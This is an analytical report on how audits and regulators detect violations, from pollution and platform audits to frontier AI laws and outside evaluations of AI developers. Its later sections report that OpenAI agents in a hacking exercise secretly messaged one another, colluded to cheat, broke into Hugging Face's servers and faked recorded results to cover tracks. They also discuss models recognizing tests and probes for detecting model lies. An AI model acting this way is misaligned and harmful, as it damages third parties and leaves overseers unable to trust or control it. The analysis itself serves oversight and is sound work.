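Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The European Commission can also demand their data, inspect their premises and fine them up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. In its rules for these audits, the Commission wrote that the audits' findings could "meaningfully inform regulatory supervision".

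In the first reports, auditors gave 18 of the 19 platforms a negative overall result, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by staff of the accounting firm KPMG. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors hired by the plants nearly always reported that chimney particles were within the limit. European auditors knew that the public would read their reports and that the Commission could get the underlying data, which may have made them more willing to criticize. But failing one of a platform's dozens of duties can be enough for a negative report, so the results don't show that the 18 platforms were badly run.

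Researchers also found that the audits avoided the harder questions. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticizes auditors for leaving illegitimate gaps in their audits and for being reluctant to interpret the law. The auditors also did little to assess systemic risks, such as the effects of the software that recommends posts and videos, and some judged platforms against benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. These auditors may check every figure correctly and still miss the harm the law is supposed to prevent.

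The second round of audits, published in late 2025, covered 23 services, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, while supervisors were concentrating on systemic risk, according to KPMG's web summary of that analysis. Auditors and supervisors were therefore finding fault in different places, perhaps because an auditor can more easily test whether a platform answers complaints than whether it harms elections.

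One auditor, FTI Consulting, was unusually critical of X, formerly Twitter, and gave it unfavorable findings on duties that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), which interprets the switch as a way to avoid carrying out FTI's recommendations. X may have had different reasons, but other auditors will have noticed that FTI lost the work after criticizing X.

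The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports were due, using X's own risk assessment and its answers to formal questions. It issued preliminary findings in July 2024, also before the audits, and in December 2025 fined X €120 million over its blue check marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission's first cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta also began before any audit appeared. Audits may have supplied supporting evidence later, but the Commission could find suspected violations without them.

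### Comparing the explanations

The table compares regimes that rely on audits or on companies' own reports. The results measure different things, so their sizes are not comparable.

| Regime | Who pays the auditor | Who rechecks | Penalty | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | Almost nobody | Closure or loss of utilities, mainly for extreme polluters | 29% of readings falsely showed compliance |
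| Gujarat, new rules | A central pool | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Same as above | 5% of readings falsely showed compliance |
| New York hiring software | The employer | City agency, mainly after complaints | $500 to $1,500 per violation per day | 18 audits found among 391 employers |
| Norwegian importers | Nobody; firms audit themselves | Environmental agency, through visits | Usually a warning first | Violations in 30% of self-audits and 54% of visits |
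| Euro-area bank models | Nobody; banks test their own models | European Central Bank | More capital or limits on the model | Risk-weighted assets up 12% after inspections |
| US-listed companies' accounts | The company | PCAOB | Public criticism and sanctions | Investor response to earnings up almost 20% |
| Danish income tax | Nobody; employers and banks report | Tax authority | Unpaid tax and possible fines | 0.3% evasion with third-party reports, 37% without |
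| EU online platforms | The platform | European Commission | Up to 6% of turnover | 18 of 19 first reports negative; effect on compliance unknown |

Gujarat's pollution board cut off some plants' utilities, so small penalties can't explain the false reports there. New York's fines aren't obviously trivial either, but employers were unlikely to face them. Penalties matter more once a regulator knows about a violation, as with banks that understate their trading risk and later pay roughly what they saved.

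Some audit requirements fail because their scope is vague, which better detection wouldn't fix. Vague scope is probably the main alternative to weak detection as an explanation for New York's missing audits, and it is also consistent with platform auditors avoiding interpreting the law. Even with full access to banks' files, the European Central Bank found it easier to order changes where its rules were specific. American accounting inspectors have detailed auditing standards, which may be one reason their program has measurable effects.

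The evidence that auditors lack skill is weaker. In Gujarat, the same audit firms produced false readings under the old rules and more accurate ones under the new rules. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies at accounting firms, the firms' auditors reported real control problems at more clients. Audit fees also rose, so the auditors had probably been doing less work than they could have. Skill may be a larger problem with hiring software, where there was no license for auditors and some guessed applicants' sex or race.

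The Gujarat reform addressed both conflicts of interest and weak checking, so their effects are hard to separate. In accounting, listed companies kept paying their auditors after inspections began and audits still seem to have improved, so checking can help even if the client pays. Changing who pays may not be enough on its own, since Chinese cities won over centrally paid monitoring firms with other contracts. X's change of auditor suggests that conflicts of interest can persist even under a regulator as powerful as the Commission.

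Of the alternative explanations, a lack of political will most complicates the claim that audits underperform because regulators cannot detect violations. New York's consumer agency missed nearly all the potential violations that the state comptroller's staff found at the same companies, though it could read the published audits just as easily. The PCAOB can still legally inspect any audit it chooses, but the people who control its budget decide how many inspectors it has, and its board decides which findings to publish. Governments that don't want a law enforced tend to underfund the people who would enforce it, so a lack of political will often leads to weak detection. An agency like New York's would need different instructions as well as more analysts.

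### How strong is the evidence?

The Danish experiment is the best evidence that people become more honest when they expect a check, because its letters changed how likely taxpayers thought an audit was while the tax rules and penalties stayed the same. But it tested taxpayers, not auditors, and the Norwegian experiment, which compared visits with self-audits, involved no hired auditor either.

No experiment has changed only the chance that someone will recheck a hired auditor's work. The Gujarat reform changed several things at once, and the evidence from surprise backchecks there under the old rules is only tentative.

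The accounting studies fill part of this gap. They concern hired auditors whose clients kept paying them, and several compare the same auditors or companies before and after inspections. However, governments decided whether to admit inspectors, and countries that refused may differ from those that agreed in ways that also affect their companies' accounts. The effect runs in the same direction across the studies, but much of the evidence on its size comes from investors' behavior. No comparable evidence exists for New York's bias audits or Europe's platform audits, because both mandates applied to everyone they covered from the start, and nobody has measured compliance under stronger and weaker checking.

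More checking achieves little when the violations it finds carry no serious penalty, as with the extra inspections in Gujarat and the banks that understated their trading risk. To get better results from extra inspectors, an agency therefore has to decide in advance what it will do about the ordinary violations they find.

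## What do the frontier AI audit laws require, and who would discover a breach?

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The state Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The audits don't begin until January 2028, so there are no results to measure yet. But the law already specifies who hires the auditor, what the state gets to see and the maximum penalty for a breach, and experience with older audit mandates suggests how those choices may work out.

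To compare Illinois with other governments, suppose a developer has publicly promised that specialists will spend two weeks testing each new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. A competitor is about to release a similar model, so the developer gives the specialists three days. In its public summary, the developer says only that they tested the model and found the risk acceptable.

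### Which companies Illinois covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

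Both tests are numerical, so a developer can't avoid the Act by describing its decisions differently, as employers can under New York City's hiring-software law. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which must publish a list of filers. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Anyone who follows the industry could notice a major developer missing from that list, so null compliance should be a much smaller problem than it is in New York City. It could still arise near the thresholds, because the Act doesn't require developers to publish how much computing power they used to train a model, and privately owned companies often don't disclose their revenue.

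Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents, but the Act's fines for breaking those duties apply only to large developers.

### What the auditor checks

From 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Act counts only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

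The Act lists ten topics for the framework, such as risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the developer's own use of its models, but the developer decides what to promise on each. It must then hire a third party every year to audit its compliance.

The auditor therefore tests whether the developer kept its promises more than whether those promises were good enough. A developer that promised two weeks of testing and allowed three days has broken its framework, but it probably wouldn't have if it had promised only "appropriate testing". Since breaking the framework can lead to a fine, a cautious lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording. The dye works would have a similar choice if the law let it set its own zinc limit.

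The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The Act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". An auditor who considered the shortened test a minor lapse by an otherwise careful developer could leave it out of the report.

The required audit also covers only one section of the Act, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports and public statements. An auditor would review the developer's incident procedures, because the framework must describe them. But the duty to report incidents to the state is in another section, so the auditor wouldn't have to confirm that the developer had reported every incident.

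An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Illinois doesn't license auditors, and the Act has no penalty for an auditor who signs a worthless report, whereas Gujarat's auditors risked losing their certification.

The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. But the developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove them, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. It is reasonable to guard against leaks, which could expose trade secrets or help someone misuse a model, but these restrictions could also leave very little for anyone to check afterward. American accounting inspectors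 judge an audit largely from the auditor's working papers, and an auditor who couldn't take notes would have few to show.

### Who hires the auditor, and who reads the report

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Act forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor must also disclose its staff's conflicts of interest. These rules don't stop a developer from replacing a critical auditor the next year, as X did after an unfavorable audit under Europe's platform law, or from buying other services from its auditor.

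The report goes first to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the state attorney general. It may redact only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must explain each redaction as far as those concerns permit. But the developer decides what to redact, and the Act gives the two offices no way to challenge those decisions. If they ask for the report, they are entitled only to a redacted version.

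The Act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public records requests if the state obtains them. Legislators evidently expected that to happen sometimes, perhaps because the attorney general might get such documents in a lawsuit. The Act itself gives neither office the power to demand them, inspect a developer or test a model.

No official has to recheck the auditor's work. The two offices must review developers' incident reports, but the Act doesn't require them to read the audits. An agency could do more than the law requires, but New York City's experience suggests that it may not.

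Funding may be less of an obstacle for the emergency agency than for most regulators, because the agency must charge large developers for its expenses in administering the Act. Each developer pays a proportional share of the cost that the agency estimates. If the agency estimated that it needed $3 million a year and the Act covered six large developers, equal shares would be $500,000 each. The Act sets no minimum budget or number of staff, so the agency could also run the program with very little of either. Hiring AI specialists would be unusual for an agency that mainly deals with disasters.

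### Incident reports and employees

A developer must report a critical safety incident to both offices within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The Act defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights but hadn't yet hurt anyone with them, the developer might not have to tell Illinois. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

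Giving specialists three days instead of two weeks isn't an incident under any of these definitions. The auditor might find it by comparing the framework with the test records, but a member of the safety team would know about it immediately.

The Act protects employees who are responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they report a violation to the state. They can use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, and a large developer must also let them report anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on its investigation. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees. Employee reports may be the most promising way to discover the shortened test. But few workers report violations to the government even when they know about them, and colleagues on a small safety team may quickly guess who complained.

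### What would a breach cost in Illinois?

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The smallest company subject to the audit requirement takes in $1 million of revenue about every 18 hours.

Under Becker's rule (c < p × F), a company complies when complying costs less than the expected penalty. Suppose an honest audit costs $2 million, and the attorney general treats a missing audit as a single first violation. Even a certain fine would then be too small to make the company comply. For a later violation with a $3 million fine, the chance of being fined would have to exceed two-thirds.

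The fine is only part of the penalty. The Act doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, but it doesn't limit their rights under other laws, so someone injured by a model could use a proven violation as evidence of negligence. The developer might also lose business customers. Suppose these losses came to $100 million whenever the state proved a violation. With the $1 million fine, the full penalty would be $101 million, and a developer would hire an auditor if the chance of paying it exceeded 2 percent. That condition would be easy to meet, because the public could see that the audit was missing.

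Suppose cutting the weapons test to three days lets the developer release its model earlier and earn an extra $30 million. With the same full penalty, the chance of discovery and punishment would have to exceed 30 percent to deter the developer. That seems unlikely when only the developer's staff and perhaps its auditor would know about the decision.

Nobody knows what an audit or a damaged reputation would cost, and these results depend heavily on the assumed $100 million in reputational and legal losses. If those losses were only $10 million, even certain discovery would not prevent the shortened test. In either case, the Act seems more likely to make developers publish audits than to make them follow their frameworks when doing so is expensive. The liability risk also gives them a reason to prefer an auditor who writes bland reports.

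### California, New York and Virginia

Illinois substantially modeled its Act on earlier laws in California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act), according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Both earlier laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but neither requires an annual outside audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that developers have 72 hours to report an incident in Illinois and New York, and 15 days in California.

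Under SB 53, developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's law creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers. This specialized office might develop more expertise than an emergency agency or a general prosecutor if the state hires people who understand the models.

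An outsider can compare a developer's framework with its later publications and notice a missing document or a contradiction. The shortened weapons test would produce neither, because the developer's summary would be accurate, though incomplete. In California or New York, the shortened test would probably be discovered only if an employee reported it or if the model later caused harm and somebody investigated.

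California has since taken steps to build a supply of auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organizations to assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

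A registry makes auditors easier to find and could let the state revoke a bad auditor's registration. California's would be especially useful if Illinois developers chose auditors from it, since Illinois has no registry. But Gujarat certified its auditors for years while they reported false pollution readings, so the value of California's registry will depend on whether anybody checks the auditors' work.

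Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study of verification organizations but does not yet require developers to undergo audits.

### A federal bill with licensed verifiers

A bill in Congress would go much further and replace most of the state rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, three of them Democrats. Its provisions come from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

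The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside examination:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Examination | Annual audit of compliance with its own framework | The same audit, plus assessments by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

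The annual audit is much like the one in Illinois, and the developer again chooses and pays the auditor. However, the federal government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, making it harder for a developer to promise only "appropriate testing". The auditor would have explicit access to the developer's staff and systems as well as its documents.

The licensed verifiers would be a larger change. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license them and set rules on their funding and conflicts of interest. A verifier would send its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The under secretary could demand the unredacted report and the materials it was based on. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary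 could order the developer to stop using or developing the model.

The bill would also allow something like a backcheck. The under secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but wouldn't have to, and the bill doesn't require a different verifier to do it. In Gujarat, engineering colleges with no stake in the original readings did the backchecks.

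The developer would still hire the verifier, so the verifier could lose business by being strict. But it could also lose its license for failing to follow its approved plan or for missing serious weaknesses. A verifier with several clients would then have more to lose from one dishonest report than from losing one client. Lawsuits would add little deterrence, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all claims over catastrophes unless a plaintiff proves willful misconduct.

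Verifiers would apply an ambitious but vague standard. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks it could cause a $10 trillion catastrophe. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000, which makes the expected loss $10 billion, but fails if the chance is one in 100, which makes it $100 billion. Because such a catastrophe has never happened, nobody has enough data to tell these probabilities apart. Bank supervisors have trouble checking default estimates even though thousands of companies have defaulted, so the under secretary would find it very hard to prove a verifier wrong.

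The penalties are much heavier than in Illinois. A violation could cost $1 million for each day it continues, so going a year without the required audit could cost up to $365 million. State attorneys general could also choose to receive reports and bring their own cases. Developers would have to report incidents even if nobody was hurt. For example, a developer would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights once it had good reason to believe one had occurred, even if nobody had misused them.

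The staffing is less certain. The bill requires the under secretary to collect fees that cover the cost of registering developers, but not the cost of licensing verifiers or reading their reports. It sets no budget for that work, so the funding would presumably depend on Congress and the Commerce Department.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own rules on frontier AI audits, risk disclosure and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic cosponsor, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this provision. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, audits under the Illinois law might never take place. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note, so the state laws would be at risk even without this bill.

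So far the bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced and no later action. In late August one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

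### The federal testing center

The Commerce Department already has a small group that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention CAISSI, but the new under secretary would need people who can evaluate models, and the center would be an obvious place to find them.

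The US center for AI safety has few resources to offer. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has since been acting director. The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

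Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees. Their account is consistent with an earlier Reuters report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news website The Information. The Reuters report describes a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to the president's science policy director and the national cyber director. The Secretary of Commerce had reportedly invited both directors to help manage the center about six months before.

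Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a closer relationship could give the center more influence and perhaps more money. Because the center no longer publishes its test results, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had softened them.

Independence would be a concern under the FRONTIER Act too. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary who licenses the verifiers, and would personally decide whether to restrict a dangerous model. An administration that wanted AI companies to move quickly could leave the strict rules in place but order no repeat assessments. In September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration hasn't explained how it will monitor them.

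### Europe's power to test a model

The European Union relies less on auditors and gives its regulator more power. Its AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees such models.

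A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on the duties in the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The developer chooses the evaluators. Meta declined to sign, but the Act's duties still apply to companies that don't sign.

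The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, using its own staff or independent experts it appoints. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also learn about problems from people other than the developer. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can complain if they think its developer has broken the rules. These companies may know much more than ordinary users about how the model behaves, though they may not want to antagonize their supplier.

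The AI Office is small compared with its responsibilities. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, many of whom work on research funding, innovation and other parts of the AI Act. That year the Commission also issued a tender worth about €9 million for outside contractors to help assess the risks of general-purpose models. The office can examine some models closely, but it will rely on developers' own reports for most of what it knows.

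The table compares how regulators might learn of a breach such as the shortened weapons test, and what they have to investigate it with.

| Regime | Most likely source | What officials can examine | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The hired auditor or an employee | A redacted audit report | Emergency agency and attorney general; developers pay the agency's costs |
| California, SB 53 | An employee | Published documents and incident reports | Emergency services office and attorney general |
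| New York, RAISE Act | An employee | Published documents and incident reports | New office in the financial regulator |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | The licensed verifier | Unredacted reports and supporting material | New under secretary; fees cover only registration |
| European Union | The developer's report, an outside evaluator or a complaint | Company documents and the model itself | AI Office, with more than 125 staff across all its work |

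Even direct access to a model wouldn't show the Commission how long the specialists had spent testing it. The Commission might discover that the model gave dangerous answers about biological weapons, but it would need the developer's records to prove that the company had cut the test short. An auditor with those records could prove this without access to the model, but couldn't tell from them whether another 11 days of testing would have found anything.

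## What do outside evaluators and incident reports reveal about frontier developers today?

Illinois won't require outside audits until 2028, so for now evaluators get whatever access to models and records the developers agree to give them.

Some developers have agreed to a fair amount of outside evaluation. Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR is a research group that tests AI models and studies how they might cause harm. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools.

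### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | Can establish | Cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the model | That the model gives a particular dangerous answer | That it would never give one, or that the developer kept its promises |
| The model's internal states | Signs that an answer is a lie or belongs to another question | How the developer behaved |
| Training records | Which data and rewards shaped the model | How it will act in unfamiliar situations |
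| Staff interviews | How people made decisions and where the evidence is | Whether staff are mistaken or holding something back |
| Internal logs | What the model and the staff did, and when | Anything the developer did not record or did not hand over |

Internal states are the numbers a model calculates between receiving a question and answering it. Queries are the easiest kind of access to grant, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

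Staff can give unreliable answers even when they are trying to help. Anthropic surveyed employees about how they used one of its models and cited the results as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

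### Three simulated audits

Developers resist giving auditors access to a model's internals because it could expose trade secrets. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this access helps an auditor, compared with more data or computing power. They used small neural networks called probes as simulated auditors. They varied how far into a model the probe could see, how many queries it could learn from, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

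In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If hiring software advances 40 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, the gap is 10 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and gave the probes 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's internals reduced it by 1 to 3.

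Internal access adds little here because auditors calculate the gap from the model's outputs, which they can already see. New York City's bias auditors would probably have gained more from complete applicant records than from access to the software's internals.

In the second task, the probe had to detect a developer that cheats. Suppose an auditor submits an application that the software would reject, and the vendor instead returns the software's answer for a similar application that would advance. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small models. For each query, they returned the answer for the most similar input with the opposite result and about the same confidence, so the false answer would look plausible.

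Each probe's score is how often it would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Seeing the software's raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. Neural networks calculate in layers, and seeing the last layer added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it retains more information about which applicant the software assessed.

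These gains bring the average score to about 0.69, so the probe would still rank the pair wrongly about three times in ten. A developer might also fake the internal states, although Goyal and colleagues think this would be harder than changing an answer. If auditors could run the model on their own computers, the developer would have no chance to swap the answers.

In the third task, the probe had to recognize lies by four publicly available language models. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer honestly or to deceive. The probe was given the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows the average scores, and the figure for the weakest combination is calculated from the others.

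| | 100 recorded replies | 3,000 recorded replies |
|---|---|---|
| No access to internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Access to the last layer only | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one layer and 100 replies was slightly better than access to 3,000 replies and no layers. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor could do nearly as well with one layer as with all of them. A developer that wants to protect its secrets might therefore be able to limit access without weakening the audit much.

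However, the probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies absent from their training data, and a real auditor would not know in advance which kind to look for. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model gave a different answer than it did under neutral conditions, the probes for two of the language models did no better than guessing. More access or more data sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the probe learned details peculiar to one kind of lie.

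The first two tasks used small artificial models with only five inputs, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to frontier models. The general result is more likely to apply, because it follows from what each auditor is trying to find out. An auditor who wants an average needs many outputs, while one who suspects the outputs are false needs something else to compare them with.

### Six days at OpenAI

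In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into that way.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the exercises were scored. By 11 July they were running their own code on the company's servers. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents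 were doing this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI invited three outsiders to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

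- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated
- whether the exercises themselves contributed to the behavior

The investigators could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behavior arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were adequate. A regulator would probably care most about those questions. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after the period under investigation ended on 13 July. OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The public knows about those warnings because OpenAI disclosed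 them in its report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

They also couldn't query the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as a research prototype not intended for release. OpenAI had deactivated it and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating the model may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would have acted worse in different circumstances.

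### How good was the evidence?

OpenAI supplied the records, so the investigators had to consider what might be missing. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from all the agents it could identify as having used the main message board.

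METR then tested whether this larger set was complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. The investigators concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An auditor could use the same method elsewhere, because a company hiding an agent would have to remove it from two sets of records. In this case, however, OpenAI supplied both sets, and the investigators had no direct access to its systems.

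The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, faking the recorded result of a command in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out more skillful ones.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also accounted for about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data for an early chart, and it tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators did not catch it lying but doubted they would have noticed if it had. Without AI assistance, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

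OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the investigation's general scope and terms. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had more than 100. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

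Readers objected to these terms in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the report's page on the forum LessWrong. One argued that the report could not be called independent because OpenAI could refuse to invite the same people next time. The investigators partly agreed, writing that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to avoid offending the plants that hired them. Declining a fee removes only part of that pressure if the evaluator still needs the company's permission to work.

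### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

The agents' attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, according to Goyal and colleagues. The law requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behavior outside an evaluation. Nobody was hurt, and the agents were being evaluated when they attacked.

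The exception makes sense for tests that deliberately provoke bad behavior, since a developer would otherwise have to report every successful test. It makes much less sense when the model leaves the test and attacks another company. Under Illinois's similar rule, a prosecutor could argue that the agents' deception counts because ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, but would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

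### Three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A developer can also ask outsiders to check its reasoning. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

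The outside evaluators thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Low capability will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve, and nobody knows whether the safeguards would then be enough.

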